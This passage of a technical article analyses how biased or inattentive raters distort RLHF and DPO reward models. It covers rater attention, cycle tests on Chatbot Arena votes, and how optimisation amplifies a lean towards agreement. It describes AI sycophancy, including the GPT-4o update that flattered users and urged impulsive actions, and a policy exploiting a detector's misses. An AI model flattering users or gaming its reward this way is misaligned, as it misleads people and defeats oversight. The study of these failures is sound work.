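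Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, report that the quality of direct preference optimisation also falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows. They prove a limit on detecting those labels. If each pair has one label, and that label is as likely to be flipped as not, even a test that uses the true gap d is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 38% for a gap of 0.5. Their method for correcting flipped labels relies on most comparisons being reliable.

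### When raters do not notice a difference

A rater who values accuracy may still miss the mistake in the forecast. *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, published in July 2026, represents this possibility with a simple formula:

observed log-odds = default lean + attention × true gap

The true gap is the difference in score that a rater would see after considering all the relevant information by the developer's intended standard. That considered judgement is the target preference. Attention is a non-negative multiplier that can differ between pairs. If it is zero, the rater's pick provides no information about the true gap. The default lean is anything that pushes the rater towards one answer regardless of the gap, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format.

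The idea comes from economists' theory of rational inattention, in which people trade the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. If κ is the effort required per unit of information, the choice depends on the difference in value between the options multiplied by 1/κ, plus a default tendency. Attention is therefore higher when information takes less effort to gather. The theory gives this formula for a choice in a particular state of the evidence. The paper applies it to observed votes as a plausible simplification, without claiming to derive it.

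In the restaurant example, the default lean is −1.0, attention is 1 and the true gap is 0.5. Suppose instead that the mistake in the forecast would ruin the business, so the true gap is 3, but raters would have to check a spreadsheet to find the mistake. If their attention is 0.25, the observed log-odds are 0.25 × 3 − 1.0 = −0.25, and only 44% pick the correct answer. With attention of 1, 88% would pick it. Inattention reduces the effect of the true gap but not the lean, so most raters may pick the worse answer even when the difference in quality is large.

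Raters can split almost evenly because two answers are close in quality or because a large difference is hard to notice. Suppose one pair has a true gap of 0.1 and attention of 1, while another has a true gap of 2 and attention of 0.05. Multiplying gap by attention gives log-odds of 0.1 in both cases, so 52.5% of raters pick the better answer, and the Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs a reward gap of 0.1. Picking the worse answer could be a serious mistake in the second pair, though it would hardly matter in the first.

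Making up for inattention takes many labels, so helping raters notice the hidden difference could be far more useful than hiring more raters. If there is no lean, and attention and the size of the gap are known, a developer needs at least 324 labels for either pair to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. Halving attention roughly quadruples that minimum. If raters gave the hidden difference their full attention, the minimum would fall to two.

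A perception experiment provides some evidence that attention varies. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on their choices varied sixfold between participants, which could reflect eyesight or effort as well as attention. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences, so response times can help estimate the size of a difference. These results may not carry over from judging angles to judging answers.

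### Why log-odds must sum to zero around a cycle

Uneven attention creates a further problem, because a single score for each answer may no longer fit the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding up the log-odds from A to B, from B to C and back to A gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, A must score 2 higher than C, which means A beats C 88% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that one set of scores can reproduce all the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers.

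Equal attention on every pair passes this test because it multiplies all the gaps by the same number. A fixed bonus for each agreeable answer also passes because it becomes part of the score. Attention that varies from pair to pair generally fails, even when the majorities are not circular. For example, most raters can prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the sizes of those majorities can still be incompatible with any set of scores.

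### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

In the paper's three-answer example, B ends up ranked above A even though the majority is right about every pair. This can also happen with larger majorities. In the version below, the true scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and raters have no default lean.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Observed log-odds | Better answer wins | Best fit predicts |
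|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

This pattern could arise if B and C show the same calculation line by line, which makes C's mistake obvious, while A uses a different method that raters find hard to compare with either.

The log-odds around the cycle sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 rather than 0, so no set of scores can fit all three. Maximum likelihood finds scores that reproduce each answer's total number of wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times, B 128 times and C 52 times. The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

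The developer can return A to first place by collecting about 1.5 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. The fitted ranking therefore depends on how often each pair is compared as well as on raters' judgements.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* applies the cycle rule to public votes from Chatbot Arena. The data contain 57,477 contests between 64 language models. The paper excludes ties, pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and models outside the largest connected group. The remaining 15,001 votes cover 74 pairs among 32 models and contain 43 independent cycles.

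Sampling error alone would stop the observed log-odds from summing exactly to zero. The analysis therefore compared the real votes with 2,000 sets of votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. For each set, it measured the share of the variation in log-odds that no set of scores could explain, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. That share was 4.2% in the real votes. In the simulations, it averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. Under the fitted model, a share of 4.2% or more would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

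The result is statistically significant but small. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit, and perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for sampling noise. No individual cycle stood out, so the evidence comes from the total. The excess remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200, but weakened to p = 0.06 when each tie counted as half a win for both models. It disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

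Limited attention is only one possible cause. The votes come from many users and prompts, and pooling them can break the cycle rule even if every user follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the users put A ahead of B by 2 and consider B and C equal, while the other half consider A and B equal and put B ahead of C by 2. Each group follows the cycle rule. In the pooled votes, A leads B by 0.8 and B leads C by 0.8, but A leads C by 2 instead of the 1.6 that the rule requires. A reward model scores answers to a particular prompt, so differences between prompts should affect it less than they affect a general ranking of chatbots. Differences between raters would remain. The platform also chose which models to compare, and the results depend on that choice.

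Careless voting can also break the rule. With 20% random flips, true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 produce observed log-odds of about 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99, so the first two no longer add up to the third. The raters who lean towards agreement in the restaurant example would pass the test, because their bias fits into a single score for each answer. The paper also proves that one generally cannot separate the true gap from attention and the default lean using votes alone.

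## Whether comparisons alone can reveal the bias

Suppose a developer knows only how raters voted on the two answers about the restaurant owner's forecast. The answer that agrees with the owner won 62% of the comparisons, a lead of 0.5 in log-odds. If the target preference is again the raters' considered judgement, at least three different descriptions of the raters fit this vote under the attention model (lean + attention × true gap).

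| Account of the raters | Lean towards agreement | Attention | True lead of the agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased towards agreement | 1.0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Unbiased | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unbiased but inattentive | 0 | 0.1 | 5 |

Another million votes would make the estimate of 62% more precise but would not help show which of these accounts is correct. Yet the accounts imply very different policies. When the starting model writes both answers equally often and β = 1, a policy trained on the true scores should pick the agreeable answer 38% of the time if the raters are biased, 62% if they are unbiased and attentive, and 99% if they are inattentive.

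### Why more pairs do not help

The vote share on one pair cannot determine three unknowns, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows in its Proposition 3 that votes on many pairs cannot either. The result covers any finite set of compared pairs in which neither answer wins every vote. For any true scores and any non-negative attention for each pair, some set of leans reproduces every vote share exactly.

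The proof solves the model for the lean:

lean = observed log-odds − attention × chosen gap

If we put this lean back into the model, the attention term cancels, leaving only the observed log-odds. Each new pair adds one observation but two unknowns, a lean and an attention level, so there are always more unknowns than observations.

Suppose raters prefer A to B by 0.5, B to C by 1.0 and A to C by 1.5. A developer who trusts them would score the answers 1.5, 1 and 0. A developer convinced that C is best could instead choose true scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, set attention to 1, and explain the votes with leans of 1.5, 2.0 and 3.5 in the same three comparisons. These leans are equivalent to a bonus of 3.5 for A, 2.0 for B and nothing for C. The reversed ranking therefore remains possible even if the lean must attach to individual answers, as a taste for agreement would.

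If the developer assumes there are no leans, the votes give the correct order of each compared pair with a clear majority, because that majority must be right. The developer still can't determine the sizes of the gaps without also assuming something about attention. But assuming there are no leans is the same as assuming unbiased feedback, and the developer can't confirm that from the votes, because a consistent bonus for agreement passes even the cycle test.

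A prior over rewards does not solve this problem. Raising the true gap slightly and lowering the lean to match leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so the data cannot distinguish the two combinations. A developer who already believes that large leans are rare will get a definite answer, but it will come from that belief rather than from the votes.

Response times can help show how large the difference between two options is. In the experiment with rotated bars, one choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target angle, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time a person took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of that difference. But a rater who never opens the spreadsheet may decide quickly however much the difference matters, and response times alone would not show the direction of raters' bias.

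### Separating values from errors

Comparisons may be too narrow a record of what raters value, and observing their behaviour in the rest of their lives might reveal more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the most favourable case, in which an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person with a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her skills and biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer has to infer both from her behaviour.

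Their Theorem 1 is that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. The one-line proof is that a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. A rater's choices and anything she says about her own biases both count as behaviour, so asking her about those biases helps only if the observer assumes that she understands herself and answers truthfully.

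Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They then construct three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
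- At every moment she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

All three absurd explanations are at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation that fits the person's behaviour. An observer can compute the behaviour from any correct explanation by applying the planner to the reward function, so a program for the behaviour need be only slightly longer than a program for that explanation. Turning the behaviour into one of the absurd explanations takes only a few more lines.

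Reversing an explanation of a rater's choices also barely changes its length. Suppose a rater wants accurate answers and is fairly good at picking them. An observer could equally say that she wants inaccurate answers and systematically picks the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations predict the same choices, but an AI system that adopted the reversed one would try to give her the least accurate answers it could.

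These proofs depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language with a very short code for the sensible explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not appear to help. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd explanations would still pass this test, with their complexity split between the two parts.

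They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that human judgements of bias contain a great deal of arbitrary detail. For example, a full account of anchoring, the pull of irrelevant numbers on people's valuations, would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is only roughly as simple as the absurd ones, so choosing the simplest explanation would still not identify it.

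People nevertheless constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. How few of these assumptions an AI system would need is an open question. The weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the rater who wants inaccurate answers, but not the person who wants to do exactly what she does, because she always succeeds.

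Knowing how a person reaches her decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has a better hand. The steps in her reasoning differ between the two cases, even though her action is the same. To use those steps, an observer would have to know what the relevant states of her brain represent, which requires further assumptions.

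### A proposed bound for biased contexts

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper, presents a more hopeful result. In its model, raters are biased in a fraction α of contexts, called hard contexts, and a learner may request up to n comparisons. The learner aims to choose the answer with the higher true reward, and γ is the average reward it loses by choosing wrongly in every hard context.

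The learner is in one of two worlds, plus or minus, and is not told which. The worlds differ only in the hard contexts, where a label favours the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in the plus world and 1/2 − ε in the minus world. In all other contexts, a label is equally likely to favour either answer.

1. Whatever method the learner uses, its expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least (γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).
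2. If an oracle tells the learner which contexts are hard, the learner can reduce its loss to any target η by taking a majority vote of the labels in those contexts. This takes about log(γ/η) / (2αε²) queries.
3. An imperfect oracle that catches only a share τ of the hard contexts raises that number by a factor of at least 1/τ, so a perfect oracle is the best of its kind.

Queries alone are not enough to overcome the bias, even if a developer can find the biased contexts. Together, the theorems suggest that enough queries would suffice, because the remaining loss shrinks exponentially, but a short calculation that is not in Gaikwad's paper shows otherwise. Suppose a hard context has two possible answers, A and B, and the worlds disagree about which is better.

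| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | A | B |
| Chance that a label favours the better answer | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 − ε |
| Chance that a label favours A | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 + ε |

In the minus world, a label favours B with probability 1/2 − ε, so it favours A with probability 1 − (1/2 − ε) = 1/2 + ε. The better answer and the direction of the bias both flip between the worlds, and the two changes cancel. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and the learner cannot determine which world it is in, however many queries it makes.

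Suppose the same amount of reward, γ, is at stake in both worlds, and the learner picks A with probability p in the hard contexts. Its expected loss is (1 − p)γ in the plus world and pγ in the minus world. These add up to γ, so at least one of them is γ/2 or more. No method can therefore guarantee an expected loss below γ/2 in both worlds, however many queries it makes. A learner that tosses a coin in the hard contexts has an expected loss of exactly γ/2 in each world.

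Theorem 1 is still true because its bound never exceeds γ/4, but it greatly understates the difficulty. With α = 5%, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 queries, the bound is about 0.4% of γ, while the best achievable guarantee is 50%.

Theorem 2 fails for every target below γ/2. Its proof treats each label as a number whose average is 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. A number recording whether the label favours the better answer has those averages, but the learner cannot observe it without already knowing which answer is better. With the same α and ε, about 4,600 queries, some 230 of them in hard contexts, should cut the loss to 1% of γ according to the theorem. After that many queries, the majority vote would favour A at least 99% of the time in both worlds. In the minus world, the learner would lose about 99% of γ, and more queries would bring the loss closer to 100%.

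Theorem 3 also fails, because it ranks oracles by how quickly the same majority vote would reach a target, and the vote cannot reach that target. Running the simulation Gaikwad describes would not expose the mistake, because the simulation reverses the better answer in the same way and measures the true reward only in the plus world, where the majority happens to be right.

The construction is easy to repair by keeping the direction of the bias the same in both worlds and telling the learner that direction. The labels then differ between the worlds, and a majority vote works. But if raters are right more than half the time, the majority no longer favours the wrong answer, and if they are known to be wrong more than half the time, the learner can reverse their verdicts. An oracle that identifies only where raters are biased is not enough, because the learner also needs the direction of the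 bias. With only two possible worlds, one trustworthy answer about a single hard context would reveal the direction.

### Learning the bias where the answer is known

A developer can sometimes correct for the raters' bias by using comparisons for which the target preference is already known. Suppose two answers are equally good by the target preference, but one agrees with the user and 73% of raters pick it. The true gap is zero, so the raters must have a lean of 1.0 towards agreement. If they have the same lean when they judge the restaurant forecast, subtracting it turns the agreeable answer's lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.5, so the answer that corrects the user is better.

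The adjustment is reliable only if the lean carries over to the restaurant forecast. If raters leaned by only 0.4 there, the agreeable answer would really be ahead by 0.1, and the adjustment would replace a correct ranking with a wrong one.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this approach on simulated agents. They used demonstrations, in which the learner watches an agent act, instead of comparisons. Twelve kinds of agent moved around small grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. One was optimal, and five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence or giving in to nearby temptations. The other six were noisy versions of the first six.

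For each kind of agent, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards to predict the agent's moves from the rewards. They then held the network fixed and looked for the rewards that best explained the agent's moves on 1,000 other grids. An ideal planner that pursued the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. It earned 79.7% when the researchers trained the network to model agents as rational with random error, and 67.0% when they trained it to model agents as perfectly rational.

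In another version, the network had no known rewards and started by imitating an optimal agent. The researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed moves. This earned 86.4%, so assuming that agents are nearly rational was almost as useful as knowing the rewards. Without that starting point, the same procedure earned only 2.6%.

The failed version still predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near rationality. It also gave the best predictions for all five biased agents without noise. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since a model can predict what an agent will do while being almost completely wrong about what it wants.

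Shah and colleagues were disappointed by the benefit of learning biases, which was "dwarfed" by the neural network's inaccuracy as a planner. Inferring rewards with an exact planner that assumed rationality worked better than using the network with known rewards on all six noise-free agents, including the biased ones. Their full results are more mixed, because the network did better on five of the six noisy agents, often by a wide margin.

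The known-reward method also assumes that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It is particularly doubtful for RLHF, because the comparisons a developer can check, such as those between arithmetic answers, may differ systematically from those nobody can check, where raters may be most easily misled.

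### How accurate the model of the rater must be

A developer will never know raters' leans exactly, but an approximate figure may be good enough. If attention is known, an error in the assumed lean changes the inferred gap by

error in the gap = error in the lean ÷ attention

With attention of 1, misjudging the lean by 0.2 shifts the estimated gap by 0.2, which can reverse the ranking only if the true gap is smaller than 0.2. With attention of 0.1, the same mistake shifts the estimated gap by 2. Misjudging attention by the same factor on every pair doesn't change the order if the lean is right. A slightly wrong model is therefore fairly safe when raters can see what matters, but it can get the ranking badly wrong when they can hardly see it.

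In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to compare correct and incorrect models of biased agents. They found that a learner that treated a biased agent's errors as random could end up worse off than if it had ignored the agent's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes random error concludes that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the distant one.

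The results were much better when the learner assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and often better than when it assumed random error. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a gradual loss of interest in the future instead of a sharp cut-off, gave better results than ignoring short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward function than rational behaviour if the learner understands the bias. In their driving simulation, a car merged into traffic under one of four possible reward functions that differed in how much they valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. One who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough. The learner's uncertainty began at 1.386, the natural logarithm of four. Watching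 the seven-step driver reduced it only to 1.383, while watching the three-step driver reduced it to 0.690.

A known bias can make comparisons more informative. Suppose raters choose between a correction and an answer that agrees, and they make no random errors. Unbiased raters' picks show only which answer is better. Raters with a known bias of 1.0 towards agreement pick the correction only when it is better by more than 1.0. The developer could combine both groups' picks to learn whether the correction is worse, better by less than 1.0, or better by more. If the size of the bias is unknown, the second group's picks are much harder to interpret.

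All of these tests used simulated agents because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers need to know someone's preferences to check whether a method has inferred them correctly. They could ask people about their preferences, but the answers may also be biased. If researchers misjudge which biases affect the answers, the method could pass the test and still be wrong about what people want.

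## How optimisation enlarges a bias

In the restaurant example, biased raters pick the answer that agrees with the owner 62% of the time, so the reward model scores that answer 0.5 higher. Suppose the starting model agrees with her in 30% of its answers and corrects her in the rest. How often the trained model agrees with her then depends on the optimisation pressure.

### The policy formula

Let k be the optimisation pressure, which is 1/β in the notation used earlier. For a single prompt, the best policy is then

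π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( k · r(y) ) / Z

Z is the average of exp(k · r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

1. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/k) · [ log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + log Z ].
2. Substituting this into the training objective, E[ r(y) ] − (1/k) · KL(π ‖ π₀), cancels the terms in π₀ for any policy π and leaves (1/k) · log Z − (1/k) · KL(π ‖ π*).
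3. The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

If all agreeable answers share one reward and all corrections share another, the formula reduces to

new odds of agreement = starting odds × exp( k × reward lead )

The starting odds of agreement are 30 to 70, or 0.43. At a pressure of 1, a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by 1.65, giving odds of 0.71 and an agreement rate of 41%. The table compares this with the policy that would result from unbiased raters, whose comparisons put the correction ahead by 0.5.

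| Pressure | Agreement rate, biased raters | Agreement rate, unbiased raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

The bias raises the share of raters who pick the agreeable answer from 38% to 62%, a change of 24 percentage points. At an optimisation pressure of 10, it raises the policy's rate of choosing that answer by 98 points. A smaller lead would have the same effect at higher pressure, and a lead of 0.05 would need ten times as much.

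The KL penalty offers little protection here because the starting model already agrees fairly often. Raising the agreement rate to 98% produces a KL divergence of only about 1.1 from the starting model, and raising it to 100% would produce 1.2. Developers often let the policy move much further than that to improve its answers in other ways.

### When rewards vary within each group

Real answers also differ in clarity, length and much else, so some agreeable answers will score below some corrections. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for this general case. Let g(y) measure any behaviour, such as agreement with a false belief. Training changes its average by

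Cov( g, exp(k · r) ) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have above-average values of exp(k · r).

Suppose g is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and the starting model agrees with probability p. The change is then

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(k · r) among agreeable answers and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the restaurant example at a pressure of 4, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.92. The change is 0.21 × 6.39 / 2.92, or 46 percentage points, which takes agreement from 30% to 76%.

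Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification is effectively eliminated when the starting model is confident of the facts, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero, but this holds only at moderate pressure. If the starting model agrees just 1% of the time, a reward lead of 0.5 raises that rate to 7% at a pressure of 4 and to 60% at a pressure of 10.

When the pressure is weak, exp(k · r) is close to 1 + k · r, and the change is approximately

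k · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeable answers − mean reward of corrections)

This gives the mean-gap condition, under which weak optimisation increases sycophancy on a prompt if agreeable answers have the higher average reward.

The averages can mislead at higher pressure, because the exponential gives most weight to the few best-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement has the higher average score, but strong enough pressure favours correction because a few corrections are excellent. The reverse can also happen. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeable answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Corrections then average 1 and agreeable answers average 0.05. Starting from 30%, the agreement rate falls to 22% at a pressure of 0.5 but rises to 93% at a pressure of 2. A developer who tested this reward model only at low pressure would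 think it discouraged sycophancy.

### From comparisons to the reward gap

To connect the reward gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They define the mixed-pair bias statistic as the average, over all such pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeable answer:

B = average of log( P(agreeable preferred) / P(correction preferred) )

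If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, B equals the gap between the two groups' mean rewards. In the restaurant example, B and the gap are both 0.5. B is specific to each prompt, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a debate. Balancing a dataset between the two sides would therefore not remove a preference for agreement.

One might expect B to be positive whenever raters usually prefer the agreeable answer, but a majority is not sufficient. Suppose 80% of agreeable answers are tactful and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% are fawning and lose to corrections 95% of the time. The agreeable answer wins 53% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are 0.62 for the tactful answers and −2.94 for the fawning ones, so

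B = 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94 = −0.09

A few heavy defeats outweigh many narrow wins, and agreeable answers have the lower average reward.

In the same example, this exception holds only under very weak pressure, which reduces agreement mainly by removing fawning answers. Above a pressure of about 0.1, the growing share of tactful answers more than offsets that reduction. If agreement starts at 30%, it reaches 39% at a pressure of 1 and 80% at a pressure of 4. The majority preference, rather than the average, predicts the outcome of strong optimisation here.

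The link between B and the reward gap can also break if no set of scores fits the raters' choices, as with the votes that failed the cycle test. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove a limit on this discrepancy. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and they differ by ε on average, the reward gap is at least

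B − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

With δ = 0.1, a B of 0.5 guarantees a reward gap of at least 0.28 if the average error is 2 percentage points, but does not guarantee any gap if the average error is 5 points.

Raters could produce a positive B in two ways. They may reward an answer for being supportive even when they don't share the user's misconception, or they may share it and reward the answer that matches their own view. If the second cause matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produce more sycophantic models. Chatbot Arena voters prefer agreement more strongly than HH-RLHF crowdworkers do, which fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it.

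### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N selection can enlarge a bias without any training. In the simplest case, every agreeable answer scores higher than every correction. If 30% of samples are agreeable, the selected answer is a correction only when all N samples are corrections, which has probability 0.7^N. The agreement rate therefore rises from 30% with one sample to 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight. It doesn't matter how much higher the agreeable answers score, because selection uses only the order of the scores.

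Shapira and colleagues also give a general formula for best-of-N. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. If ties are negligible, selection changes the average of g by

N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

In the simplest case, N = 2, U averages 0.85 among agreeable answers and 0.35 among corrections. The covariance is 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105, and doubling it gives 0.21, the increase from 30% to 51%. With larger N, only answers at the very top of the ranking have much weight. At N = 100, an answer that outscores 99% of the others has a weight of 0.37, while one that outscores 90% has a weight of about 0.00003.

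Overlap between the groups slows the increase considerably. If rewards in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the agreeable group's average is 0.5 higher, agreement only rises from 30% to about two thirds at N = 1,000.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

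The agreeable answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply. The researchers then split the prompts by which group of answers had scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model, which had not been instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. That language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

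The opposite trends support the theory of optimisation. They were not guaranteed, because the reward gap came from a different model's answers. They are much weaker evidence about human bias. A reward model may give a false answer a higher reward because raters favoured agreement, or because it does not encode the relevant fact, and the experiment did not separate these causes. The instructions also affected style. One instruction was never to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, which probably made the agreeable answers sound more confident and encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. In one prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the 30–40%, some of the agreement was not sycophantic.

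The theorems assume that the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any set of scores, and that training finds the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models and training algorithms only approximate these conditions, and that the approximations could change the predicted effect.

### A penalty on agreement

Suppose a developer wants to keep the benefits of RLHF but stop it from making the model more sycophantic. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model does, Shapira and colleagues find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. The developer can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief, where

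λ = max{ 0, (1/k) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) }

In the restaurant example, λ is 0.5 at every pressure, which exactly cancels the lead and keeps the agreement rate at 30%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two corrections, or of any two agreeable answers, so training can still improve the clarity or style of both kinds of answer. But the penalty only stops agreement from increasing, whereas unbiased raters would have reduced it to 5% at a pressure of 4.

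Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that prevents sycophancy from rising on average, though it can still rise on individual prompts. Suppose agreement starts at 50% on two prompts, with a reward lead of 1 on the first and −1 on the second. At a pressure of 4, agreement rises to 98% on the first and falls to 2% on the second. The average is still 50%, so the required penalty is zero.

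Either version needs a detector that recognises agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that stances are often implicit, that neutrality can be hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that a model in training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector in the restaurant example misses 5% of the agreeable answers, and the developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward of those it catches. At a pressure of 10, the missed answers keep their reward advantage and grow from 1.5% of all answers to 69%. Total agreement rises from 30% to 78%, while the detected rate falls from 28.5% to 9%.

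The developer must also know which user beliefs are false, because penalising agreement on every prompt would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Where the developer does know, rewarding accuracy directly may be simpler. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

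### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

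The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

The theory makes this plausible, because a modest change in the weights can change which response the combined reward favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1.0 higher than a correction. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, agreement leads by 0.1. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, then at a pressure of 10 the first combination lowers agreement to 5% and the second raises it to 54%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

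OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy before it released the update. Results from its other automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data. A trial that measures whether users like a model cannot reveal that the reward overvalues pleasing them, because the same bias affects both the trial and the reward.

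OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The case therefore supports the theory but does not establish how much of the sycophancy came from biased feedback.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, they tested three open models after each stage of training. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores, in per cent, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training.

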